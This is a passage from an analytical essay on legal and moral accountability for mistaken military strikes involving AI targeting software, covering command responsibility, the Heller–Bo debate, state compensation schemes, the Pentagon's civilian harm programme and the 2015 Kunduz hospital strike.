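A court could try to get round this by asking whether the software's error would have been a crime if a human had made it, but that would not help much. If a human analyst had honestly mistaken the family's car for a bomb, the analyst would not have committed a war crime, and the sleeping colonel would not be liable for one. Unless the law treats software more harshly than people, the colonel would also escape liability if the program made the mistake. If the law does treat software more harshly, the proposal would be much closer to the strict liability that Scharf and Bazzy oppose.

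Extending the doctrine to developers and procurement officers stretches it further, because a programmer who delivered the software two years before a strike usually has no effective control over that strike.

The accessory theory has a similar problem. The provision the court used against Katanga covers people who contribute to a crime committed by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga's militia had such an intention, but software has no intentions for a contributor to know about. If a group of human commanders intended to attack civilians and used AI to find them, an engineer who knowingly helped could be an accessory under the existing rule, without the software being called a co-perpetrator. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest at one point that contributors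 could be liable if they should have known what they were enabling, which is a lower standard than the provision sets.

They say flexible judges could make these changes without a new treaty. ICC judges have limited room to do so, because article 22 of the court's statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Lawyers could dispute whether this rule also covers command responsibility. The court narrowed that doctrine for human subordinates in Bemba's case, so it seems unlikely to expand it to software.

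The duties that Scharf and Bazzy describe are still sensible, and a legislature could impose them without treating software as a soldier. A statute could make it an offence for anyone who accepts or runs a targeting system to fail, through serious carelessness, to test it, monitor it or act on known errors. Prosecutors would have to prove the carelessness, but not that the software or the officer who trusted it had committed a crime. The colonel who never asked how often the system mistook family cars for bombs could then face trial even if the captain had done nothing wrong.

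## The view that human soldiers already escape blame for honest mistakes

The captain can escape a war crimes conviction for the deaths in the white saloon even if no software was involved, because a drone crew's honest mistake protects the captain as much as a program's error would. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, bases part of his defence of autonomous weapons on this point. He argues that if no one can be blamed for some of the deaths a machine causes, the machine is no worse in that respect than the soldiers it replaces, unless this happens more often with the machine.

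### Soldiers as they are

Critics tend to compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) draws on decades of psychological experiments to argue that this soldier does not exist.

In one experiment, American military cadets had to decide quickly whether men were holding guns or everyday objects. They were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun if they had just seen a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. In another, students who held a gun saw more guns in other people's hands than students who held a ball. When suspects either had a gun or were trying to surrender, anxious police officers made the wrong choice almost 20 per cent of the time, nearly double the rate of calmer officers. Fifty-nine per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian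 cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants.

People in jobs closer to the captain's also made errors. Operators of the Patriot air defence system judged the same aircraft differently depending on whether a misleading clue came early or late. In a simulation, officers trained in ship air defence showed several biases at once, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

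Training does not seem to solve the problem. Heller cites US and Canadian military reviews that were pessimistic about it. Soldiers can learn to argue against their own first conclusion, but in combat they seldom have time. Teaching people about biases does not reliably reduce them.

### The gap that already exists

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes serious hurdles to holding any person accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Heller replies that this counts against the weapons only if they create a larger accountability gap than the one armed forces already have.

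Heller gives examples of the existing gap in accountability. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, sincerely taking it for a tank, has not committed a war crime. Neither has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, believing they are Taliban fighters. Heller says this is true even if the belief was grossly negligent. Their commanders are not liable either. If an autonomous weapon makes the same errors and nobody foresaw them, the legal result is the same.

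Heller thinks having many people involved may even help prosecutors. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known of this weakness, but the programmer who tested it may have, and could then be guilty of aiding a war crime. Heller finds only one narrow gap in command responsibility specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when a member of a group is guilty, investigators cannot identify which member, and the group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

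Heller's legal argument is sound for war crimes, at least at the ICC. But it leaves out lesser penalties, so his comparison makes the existing gap in accountability for human soldiers look wider than it is on paper. A court-martial can convict a careless captain of dereliction, and a commander can reprimand an analyst who misread a video. If software misreads the same video, there may be no careless person to reprimand.

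### Counting deaths and counting blame

Testing Heller's claim would require knowing how many civilians die in mistaken attacks under each way of fighting, and what share of those deaths nobody is to blame for. Multiplying the two gives the size of the gap. The figures below are invented, and the first three rows assume the same number of strikes.

| Way of fighting | Civilians killed by mistake | Deaths with someone to blame | Deaths with nobody to blame | Share with nobody to blame |
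|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers alone | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Soldiers with a good AI system | 60 | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Soldiers with a mediocre AI system | 90 | 9 | 81 | 90% |
| Soldiers with the good system, making five times as many strikes | 300 | 30 | 270 | 90% |

With the good system, 40 fewer people die and the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame falls from 70 to 54, although those deaths make up a larger share of the total. A critic who looks only at the share would reject a system that reduces both numbers. Heller asks whether machines make unaccountable errors "more often", so he seems to mean the number, and by that measure the good system does better.

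The mediocre system is a harder case because it saves ten lives but adds eleven deaths for which nobody is to blame. Any system has this problem if it causes between 78 and 99 deaths and nobody is to blame for 90 per cent of them. By Heller's own test, the accountability objection would have some merit here. He would probably still choose the system, because he judges weapons by their consequences and wants as few civilian casualties as possible. But he would need to explain why saving a life matters more than being able to hold someone accountable for a death.

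The last row is the most worrying for a commander whose software can propose a thousand targets a day, because each strike is safer than before but three times as many civilians die in total. Heller considers a similar problem for whole wars. He thinks the best objection to autonomous weapons is that, by reducing casualties, they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most modern weapons have had this effect.

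### Bo's reply

In a 2025 *Harvard National Security Journal* symposium on Heller's article, Bo accepts that human judgement has limits and that an accountability gap already exists. She objects first to treating soldiers and machines as alternatives. Most armed forces plan to combine the two, so an error may start with an engineer's label, affect the score shown on a screen and end with an officer's hurried approval. It would be hard to say whether the human or the machine had made the error.

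In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his reply to the symposium, Heller (2025) says that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers, and gives Ukraine as an example. He agrees that researchers should also study mixed teams. He sees no reason to regret the influence of decision-support software on soldiers if it helps them identify targets more accurately, and whether it does is an empirical question.

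His comparison can still answer this objection if it covers whole teams. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* rejects direct comparisons of human and machine reliability, and proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use conventional ones. Comparing the captain's unit with and without the software in the same way would show how many people die by mistake, but investigators would still have to examine each error to find out whether anyone was to blame.

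Comparing whole teams can also give surprising results. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study of data from Afghanistan in 2010–11 which found that drones were ten times more likely than conventional strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties, despite their reputation for precision. The drones may have flown different kinds of mission, so the figure does not prove that their crews made worse decisions, but it does show that a precise weapon is not enough to make a strike safe.

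Bo also asks how anyone can compare AI errors with human targeting errors without good statistics on the human ones. Heller answers that psychologists have measured how people decide under stress and that armies know how well their soldiers shoot. Bo has the better argument. The experiment with anxious police officers suggests that fear increases mistakes, but it cannot be used to estimate how many of 1,000 deliberate strikes will hit the wrong people. Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan alone. These figures describe why civilians died, but an error rate also depends on the number of strikes, and seventy deaths from misidentification could come from 100 strikes or from 10,000.

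The missing baseline is a particular problem for Heller because he requires a state that wants to use the weapon to show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of combat. A state that has never measured its soldiers' errors cannot show this, so Heller's test would rule out the weapon until someone had measured them. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law article on autonomous weapons, calls whether they can outperform humans an "ongoing debate" and takes no side.

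Bo next objects that classifying objects accurately is not the same as making legal judgements, because distinction and proportionality require someone to interpret a situation. Heller replies that the law of armed conflict mostly relies on simple, visible categories. Soldiers may attack a tank or an enemy in uniform without asking what anyone intends, and a soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag. A machine could learn to recognise these things. He accepts that some cases need human understanding, such as children playing with realistic toy guns, and that machines may never match soldiers in close fighting in cities.

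Heller is convincing about tanks and uniforms. But the captain faced a family in an ordinary car, and many of the misidentifications in Afghanistan and Iraq probably involved people without uniforms too. Simple categories help least in these cases, which account for much of the existing accountability gap. Proportionality is also difficult for machines to judge, though Heller points out that soldiers have no reliable way to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage either.

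Bo's last objection is that an existing accountability gap is no reason to accept another. In her view, the gap exists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm, governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and people believe mistakes are inevitable. She wants the law to adapt to errors that many people and machines produce together, without simply blaming the operator. The accountability gap is not one of the five topics Heller's answer covers.

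Bo and Heller could both be right about the accountability gap. Heller asks whether the gap justifies banning a weapon, and it does not if soldiers would cause as many deaths for which no one could be blamed. But that comparison does not show that lawmakers should leave the gap alone, which is the question Bo raises. A legislature could allow the good AI system and still punish anyone who was seriously careless in testing it.

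The other contributors to the symposium reject more of Heller's approach. In passages that Heller quotes from *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that comparing humans and machines side by side is unproductive and that Heller treats the human soldier as irredeemably flawed. He replies that they offer no evidence that anyone can remove soldiers' biases. He says his own view is a prediction that evidence could prove wrong.

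### Mistakes that are honest but still blameworthy

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew had been expecting a suicide attack in a similar car. The Air Force general who investigated the strike for the Pentagon cited confirmation bias and called the strike an honest mistake. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale (2023) argue that this phrase excuses too much.

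Talbert and Wolfendale argue that people can deserve moral blame for harm they did not foresee if they failed to foresee it because they cared too little about the victims. Investigators should therefore ask whether the people involved tried hard enough to find out who was in the car. As a minimum standard, Talbert and Wolfendale suggest the care that American planners would demand if an enemy's operations put American civilians at risk. The careless captain, who skipped the second look at the video, would fail this test. A general who accepted a targeting system with an error rate that nobody would tolerate near an American town might also fail it.

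They also use the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between two kinds of unintended civilian death. In a genuine accident, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Other deaths recur predictably because of an armed force's rules, weapons and habits, even if each one surprises the crew involved. Crawford found that civilian deaths rose and fell when the US military changed its rules of engagement or procedures.

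This finding weakens Heller's case. He argues that the most promising way to reduce the effect of emotion on decisions is to change the setting in which people decide, and that armies cannot do this because combat imposes the setting. But an armed force does choose how many analysts check a video and how certain they must be before a strike, even if an infantryman in an alley may have no control over his setting. If such choices reduce deaths without removing anyone's biases, the human error rate depends partly on policy. A fair comparison would then be between the machine and soldiers working under the best rules the force could realistically adopt.

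Talbert and Wolfendale write about moral blame, which is easier to assign than criminal guilt, since a court cannot convict an officer for caring too little. But the legal scholar Adil Haque, whom they cite, reads the Rome Statute as Heller does and proposes a new war crime of negligent killing to close this gap in the law.

### What accountability is for

Whether fewer deaths can make up for less blame depends on why we blame people. Heller treats the accountability objection as mainly about deterrence, since soldiers who see war crimes go unpunished are more likely to commit them. Deterrence is a way of preventing deaths, so fewer deaths can outweigh a loss of deterrence. But the count has to include deaths in later years. Heller cites evidence that people decide somewhat better when they know they will have to answer for their decisions, though this does not remove their biases. If officers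 stop expecting questions about strikes that software recommended, they may check those strikes less, and the good system's 60 deaths could become 80.

Desert, by contrast, concerns whether wrongdoers get the punishment they have earned. If nobody was at fault for a death, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment, however terrible the death was, so the 54 deaths without a culprit under the good system are not failures of desert. Desert fails when someone was careless or indifferent and the law could not punish them, and saving other people's lives does not make that person's escape any fairer.

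Armed forces also hold people to account to learn from mistakes, and here software may have an advantage. Heller notes that scientists have reduced bias in AI systems outside the military, and a correction can reach every copy of a program at once. An inquiry can also produce lessons without blaming anyone, as the one into the careful captain's strike would if it recommended a clearer warning signal. But learning does require an investigation, and a force that sees nobody to punish may not hold one. Learning, like deterrence, ultimately matters because it prevents deaths, so fewer deaths could make up for some lost learning.

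Casualty numbers matter least when considering what answers victims are owed. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from the principle that people should be able to demand that other people answer for killings. A villager would probably choose a good AI system over soldiers alone before a war, because it is less likely to kill anyone in the village, but cannot be expected to accept the survival of 40 strangers as an explanation if a strike then kills their daughter.

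Some critics would reject the trade-off even before the war. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in a passage Heller quotes that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a human. Heller thinks it is wrong to reject weapons on such grounds if they would spare civilians. Heyns's objection is weaker against decision support, where a person still decides, as long as that person has time to think.

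Much of what victims are owed does not depend on finding someone to blame. The United States offered compensation to the families of the people killed on Flight 655 while finding nobody culpable. Fogarty's investigation also established, almost second by second, what the crew had seen and believed. If an armed force cannot reconstruct why its software selected a car as a target, it could still offer the family compensation, but it could not tell them why they were attacked.

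## The view that armed forces and states should answer for repeated error

If a captain's strike kills a family by mistake, the state, not the captain, will pay any compensation. Some scholars think the responsibility of states and armed forces should extend far beyond compensation. They argue that many mistaken strikes result from how a force collects information, trains its staff and records its errors, so punishing one officer leaves the causes in place.

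### Why replacing the officer may change little

If the army removes the captain after the strike on the white saloon, the next captain will still receive the same kind of vague warning, use the same camera and rely on the same drone crews, and may well kill another family.

Hathaway and Khan studied the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They distinguish reckless decisions from systemic mistakes, in which a series of earlier choices creates unnecessary risk even if no single strike is reckless. For example, staff may repeatedly miss people sheltering indoors or fail to foresee that a bomb will set off explosives stored nearby.

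The assessments did little to reveal such patterns. Their format had no boxes for the causes of an error, so nobody could easily count how often each cause recurred. In one case from Iraq, someone had submitted a video showing the entrance of a house. The report concerned a funeral, and apparently for that reason the officer searched the strike logs only for the nearest cemetery. The officer found nothing and closed the case. The military then told the public that it had reviewed video of the strike, though the assessment included no such review.

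An invented example shows why discipline alone may achieve little. Ten officers each approve 20 strikes a year. Nine hit the wrong target in 5 per cent of their strikes and the tenth in 10 per cent, for a total of 11 wrong targets a year. Replacing the worst officer with one who matches the other nine cuts the total to 10. Keeping all ten but adding a second analyst who catches half of the errors cuts it to between five and six.

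The calculation leaves out deterrence. If the dismissal frightened the other officers into checking more carefully, the total would fall further, but fear would have to cut everyone's errors by almost half to match the effect of the second analyst. That seems unlikely for errors that officers do not know they are making. It is more plausible for skipped checks, which they know about.

### What a state already owes

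Under the rules on state responsibility, a state must answer for its forces' breaches of international law and repair the harm they cause. A claimant must prove a breach, but not that any particular soldier had a guilty mind. This removes much of the difficulty AI creates for a criminal court. An officer who approves a software recommendation acts for the state, so the strike is the state's act even if neither the officer nor the programmer committed a crime.

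The state still owes reparation only if it has breached a rule. If an honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule, as Milanovic argues, the state owes nothing for the careful captain's strike. It does owe reparation for the careless captain's strike, because that captain failed to take feasible precautions. A claimant might also combine what different people knew. If headquarters had learned that the software often mistook family cars for bombs and never told the captain, the captain may have acted reasonably even though the state as a whole failed to take feasible precautions.

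Few families benefit from these rules. *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman, 2013) calls compensation under the law of armed conflict "depersonalized" because the law does not treat the injured person as the claimant. The claim normally belongs to the victim's state, so a family whose government is allied with the attacker may have nobody willing to bring a claim.

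Even a successful claim can take many years and end in an imprecise award. In 2022 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wartime harm to people, property and the environment. The case began in 1999. Abraham recounts in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the court did not explain how it reached the figure, and that one of its own judges described such sums as "snatched from thin air". But the court could award a single sum for mass harm without tracing each death to a particular act, which a criminal court could not do.

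### A duty to learn from mistakes

Khan, a journalist, took no part in the reform proposals in Hathaway and Khan's article. Hathaway objects that the law of armed conflict examines one strike at a time, so "the slate is wiped clean after every strike." In the al-Jadida district of Mosul, for example, US forces attacked two snipers and killed 101 civilians. The military had not known about the civilians or about explosives in the area, so it judged the strike proportionate based on what it had expected.

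Hathaway's proposed remedy relies on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to "respect and ensure respect" for them. The ICRC's 2016 commentary interprets this as a duty to prevent violations, starting in peacetime. Hathaway argues that this duty could include identifying and correcting faults that repeatedly kill civilians. This proposed reading is not settled law, and the United States already resists another part of the commentary, on states' duties regarding the forces they support.

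Hathaway also suggests comparing the harm a force expects with the harm it causes. If staff predicted 40 civilian deaths over a year and their strikes killed 120, the force would have to multiply its predictions by three the next year. A strike expected to kill two civilians would count as killing six, and might no longer be proportionate. A force that had overestimated the harm would gain some freedom to strike.

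The multiplier would not have helped at al-Jadida, because three times an estimate of zero civilian deaths is still zero. An added allowance would work better. For example, if 100 strikes with an estimate of zero killed 60 people in total, staff could add 0.6 deaths to the next such estimate. Either method gives a force a reason to undercount deaths afterwards, so someone outside the force would have to count them. Hathaway accepts that reliable figures would be hard to obtain.

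Other proposals are more modest. Hathaway would have crews keep filming for perhaps 30 minutes after a strike, and have an independent team investigate instead of the unit that fired. She would also hold staff responsible for consistently underestimating civilian deaths, and discipline people who fail to keep strike records. Her systemic approach therefore still includes individual penalties, but for failures that are easy to prove and don't happen under the pressure of combat.

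The article leaves open whether someone who sets up an AI system must correct it once it starts making mistakes, but Hathaway's reasoning fits software well. A flaw in a program will keep producing the same error until someone changes the program or stops using it. If a system had already mistaken three family cars for targets, a state could hardly claim that a fourth such mistake was unforeseeable.

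### Paying without proof of fault

The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for a "war tort" when an autonomous weapon seriously violates the law of armed conflict, even if no person acted wilfully. A tort is a civil wrong, for which a court orders compensation instead of punishment. Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to every kind of weapon and to lawful attacks, so the state would have to compensate the family even in the careful captain's case.

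Crootof's case for payment over more prosecutions starts from the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". War involves lethal accidents, and the rule of proportionality accepts some of them. In the 2016 article, Crootof argues that if negligence were a war crime, every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutors would bring either political cases or none. The law also could not single out AI for long, because it would be hard to justify prosecuting one careless officer but not another who was equally careless with a different weapon and killed as many people.

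This argument is more convincing for international war crimes than for military justice. American courts-martial already punish negligent homicide and dereliction of duty without making every commander a criminal. An offence limited to serious carelessness in testing or running a targeting system would not do so either.

Abraham summarises Crootof's practical reasons for making the state pay. The state can afford to pay, is well placed to prevent the harm, and can spread the cost across its taxpayers. The victim also does not have to find out which of many people made the mistake. That would help with AI, since a family in a war zone could never establish whether the fault lay in the training data, the threshold or the approval.

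More recently, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) proposed in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states compensate any civilian their military operations harm. The proposal builds on an existing model. For about 80 years, the United States has required compensation for civilian contractors injured or killed by war. As with workers' compensation, payment would depend on the injury rather than on fault.

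### Objections to making the state pay

Abraham objects that Crootof's scheme treats war too much like peacetime. In peacetime, owners often have to pay when their dog bites someone, even though owning a dog is lawful. But people generally may not injure each other without consent in peacetime, whereas injuring others is part of the purpose of war. Under Crootof's scheme, a state would owe compensation even for deaths that the law of war allowed. Abraham would require payment only after a breach of that law, and would leave the claim with the victim's state.

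The objection is right about soldiers but weaker about civilians, whose deaths are never a legitimate aim of an attack. One can consistently hold that a commander could lawfully accept a risk to a family and that the family should not bear the whole loss. Abraham shows, however, that a compensation scheme should avoid describing every payment as the remedy for a wrong. Donilon and colleagues' model of workers' compensation largely avoids this problem.

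Compensation could also be expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $100,000 per death, a war that killed 5,000 civilians would cost the attacker $500 million, before any payments for injuries or destroyed homes. A rich state could easily pay that and might come to treat it as a fee for carelessness, while a poor state might be unable to pay. Supporters can answer that families already bear these losses and that payment only shifts the financial burden to the attacker. A fund would still need rules against false claims and a way to verify deaths in places its staff cannot visit.

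Liability's effect on incentives is uncertain. The treasury pays, so the general who sets the pace of strikes may never notice the bill. According to Abraham, Crootof herself doubts that liability would directly make states more careful, though it might do so indirectly. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, expects liability without fault to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. An enemy might, for example, place its troops among civilians partly to increase what the attacker has to pay. Charging payments to the budget of the command responsible would at least show the cost to someone who could reduce it.

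Officers may also become less careful if they know the state will pay for their mistakes. Supporters answer that officers could still be prosecuted, just as a violent attacker can face both a criminal trial and a civil claim. This answer holds only if armed forces continue to discipline people, and a state that had already paid the family could easily decide that the matter was closed.

Hathaway considers a broader objection, drawn from the historian Samuel Moyn, that making war more humane makes it easier to continue. She replies that news of terrible mistakes has done little to reduce American support for such operations. She also cites research from Iraq which found that civilians saw armed forces as less legitimate where those forces had taken less care to protect them. If that holds elsewhere, preventing mistakes also serves the military's own aims.

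### Checks before and after a strike

Lawyers review a new weapon before a force uses it. They ask, among other things, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. Additional Protocol I requires such reviews, and the United States conducts them under its own policy.

These questions suit a bomb better than a targeting program, whose accuracy depends on the region, the data and the threshold. It is also unclear whether software that only gives advice counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", the terms the protocol uses. A state could review such software anyway, and repeat the review whenever engineers update the model or a commander uses it in a different kind of war.

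Auditing strikes afterwards can find errors that no reviewer foresaw. Investigating only the strikes that someone complains about will miss many of these errors, because survivors may be unable to complain or may not know whose aircraft it was, so a random sample is better. If auditors closely examined 100 strikes out of 1,000 and found four that hit the wrong people, the true rate would probably be between 1 and 10 per cent. Even that wide range would give Heller and Bo the human baseline that their argument lacks. Auditors could also record which strikes began with a software recommendation and compare their error rate with that of the other strikes.

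Outside auditors can also examine the procedures. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, announced that it would evaluate how US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, selects and approves its targets.

Compensation payments already exist but are unreliable. The main American scheme for foreign claims can pay for a crash with an army lorry but not for a death in combat. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* examines this "combat exclusion". Commanders can offer condolence payments for combat deaths, but these are voluntary and do not admit liability. Donilon and colleagues describe the existing national systems, including the American one, as inconsistent, incomplete and arbitrary.

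### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

The United States came closest to putting the systemic view into practice in 2022. In January, after the mistaken Kabul drone strike and reporting by the *New York Times*, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), released in August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline at the end of September 2025. In a footnote, the department said the plan did not imply that the law required these measures.

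Civilian harm mitigation means the staff, procedures and data that a force uses to foresee, reduce, investigate and respond to harm to civilians. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with an initial staff of about 30, to advise commands and study past mistakes. Each major command would get a team to study civilian life in the area of operations. The plan suggested that these teams include a civil engineer and an urban planner, who might notice that a strike on a power station would also cut off a hospital's water.

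One objective dealt entirely with mistaken identification and cognitive bias. Commands were to set up red teams, staff who challenge the prevailing view. A red team might have asked the captain what else the containers could hold. Personnel would receive training on bias before deployment, and each command would publish a policy on how certain its staff must be of a target's identity. The Joint Staff would standardise the words for certainty, so that "probably" meant the same to an analyst and a pilot.

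Another objective was a single database of strikes, reports of harm, investigations and payments. The plan also told commands to borrow from the military's safety investigations, which try to find causes rather than assign blame. Witnesses speak more freely when nobody will use their statements to punish them, but a prosecutor may need those statements. A force therefore needs separate inquiries for learning and for discipline if it wants to do both well.

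The military carried out some of these measures. The Army held its first new red team course in the autumn of 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command made its own bias training part of mission rehearsals. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), whose report gives both figures. It had fully completed none by the deadline.

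Some of the delay came before the change of administration in January 2025. Commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which office was responsible for each action. User tests showed that the database was still unusable.

In February 2025 the acting head of policy at the Pentagon and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the center. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the department's policy on civilian harm. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, and its June budget proposed cutting the programme's funding and posts. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but by then much of the programme had stopped. The steering committee no longer met, many staff had left or moved to other jobs, and the Army had stopped paying for the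 database and the red team instructors.

The bias measures had gaps even before the cuts. The Joint Staff had put common terms for certainty into its doctrine, but the inspector general objected that doctrine is only advice and that nobody had set a standard level of certainty for identifying a target. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required one, which seems right, as its wording mentions only terminology. But agreeing on what "probable" means is of limited use if commands differ on whether to strike a probable target.

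The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law and asked the Joint Staff to give commands sample material, such as bias training and identification policies. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the compliance plan was unnecessary because the department had appointed the official the law requires and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law requires that official to oversee a working policy, and listed both recommendations as unresolved.

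A Just Security commentary went further, saying that the report shows the Pentagon is violating federal law and noting doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The center's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026).

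In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties, The Intercept reported in August 2026. According to a headline on the same site, the department had brought in AI assessments while cutting its civilian protection staff, which would leave fewer people to check those assessments.

Nobody knows how many lives the programme saved or how many people have died because of the cuts. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, and the Pentagon refused. The loss of the database is easier to assess. The military had stopped funding it, though it could have helped corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander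 overseeing the war in Iran said that the United States had no means to corroborate such reports, according to The Intercept.

### Comparable measures for soldiers and AI systems

An armed force can take most of the same measures to prevent another error by an AI system as it takes with a soldier. The exceptions are measures that depend on the soldier caring about what happens.

| What a force can do to a soldier | What it can do to an AI system | What has no counterpart |
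|---|---|---|
| Question the soldier | Review the logs and rerun the recommendation | Testimony about what someone believed and why |
| Retrain the soldier | Correct the data or settings and retest | A personal effort to do better |
| Suspend the soldier | Restrict the system to certain places, targets or tasks | Worry about losing the post |
| Remove the soldier | Withdraw the system | Disgrace and a lost career |
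| Punish the soldier | Nothing equivalent | Deserved punishment, and fear of it |

Logs can be more reliable than memories, as the Vincennes tapes showed. Investigators can also rerun a recommendation a thousand times with small changes, which they cannot do with a captain's decision. They might find that the car's score drops sharply when they remove its colour from the data. But even with a copy of the software as it was on the day, they may learn which details affected the score without learning why those details seemed to indicate a bomb. If the program can also generate a written explanation, that explanation may not match how it produced the score.

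A correction that reaches every copy of a program can also introduce new errors in all of them, so retesting matters more than it does after retraining one officer. Suppose testers show the corrected system 300 new videos of civilians and it flags none of them. Its false alarm rate could still be 1 per cent, because a system with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. In the region of a million adults described earlier, a rate of 1 per cent put 9,800 civilians on the list. To rule out a rate above 0.01 per cent with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 videos.

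Restriction is more flexible for software than for people. A commander could stop the system from proposing vehicles but let it keep looking for missile launchers, allow it to work only in the region where testers have checked it, or raise the threshold. A suspended soldier usually stops doing the whole job, though an army can also limit a soldier to certain duties.

Withdrawing a targeting program is harder than removing an officer. If one captain is removed, the other officers keep working, but every copy of a program may share the same flaw, so withdrawing it could leave a whole command without a tool it relies on. Commanders will be reluctant to do that in the middle of a war. To make withdrawal realistic, a force has to keep an earlier version ready and enough staff who can work without the software. It should also decide in advance how many errors will trigger a withdrawal, and give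 the decision to someone who does not depend on the system to meet a daily quota.

Punishing a soldier has no counterpart for software, for the reasons Sparrow gave, and deleting one program has no deterrent effect on others. Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that nobody should face criminal liability for an autonomous weapon's violation if nobody acted wilfully. That goes too far for national military law, under which a general who ignored repeated warnings about the software could be held liable for dereliction of duty.

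The government can also withhold payment from the company that supplied the software. This is the nearest equivalent to docking a soldier's pay, and could give the company a reason to test more carefully. But the government can do this only if the contract sets a maximum error rate and someone measures the actual rate once the system is in use.

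## How often soldiers have been punished for mistaken strikes

An army can punish a soldier but not a program, though this difference matters less if armies seldom punish soldiers for mistaken strikes. The American record is probably the most complete one available to the public. It includes three famous strikes and more than 200 lesser-known incidents. Commanders penalised 16 people after one of the famous strikes and nobody after the other two, and the files on the lesser-known incidents record no penalties.

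### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. The gunship was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops who were trying to retake the city from the Taliban. The crew thought it was attacking a former prison about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had occupied.

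According to Margulies's reconstruction, the gunship took off early after a report that US troops were under attack, and nobody had time to load the no-strike list, which gave the hospital's correct position. The satellite link then failed, so the crew could not receive the list by email. Ground forces told the crew to look for an arch-shaped gate. Many buildings in the area had one, but the crew took the hospital's gate as a match. Over the next hour the crew repeatedly asked whether the target was a large T-shaped building, and the ground team confirmed that it was. The crew was looking at the hospital, but the ground force commander, who could not see what the crew saw, had the prison in mind.

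MSF began contacting US officials about 11 minutes after the firing started. When a headquarters asked the crew about the hospital, the crew said they had not hit it, only the T-shaped building and neighbouring buildings. The firing stopped about 19 minutes after MSF's first call.

U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the attack to human errors made worse by process and equipment failures. The crew's reliance on a common type of gate looks like confirmation bias, though the summary does not mention cognitive bias.

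The ground force commander's conduct is harder to excuse. The rules of engagement allowed air power only in response to a hostile act against US forces. He told investigators he had seen an attack on a friendly convoy, but video, radio transcripts and tracking data contradicted him, and he could not have seen the convoy from where he was. The Recorder (2016) reported that the investigators called the strike a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist". They concluded that he had "willfully violated" the rules, so even an attack on the prison would have broken them.

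*Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that commanders suspended one officer from command, reprimanded seven people, sent six to counselling and ordered two to retrain. One of the 16 was a two-star general. Commanders also sent five people out of Afghanistan and set up boards to review whether three of the crew should keep their flight certification, according to Central Command's summary. Nobody faced a court-martial. Central Command accepted that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crimes" usually refers to intentional acts.

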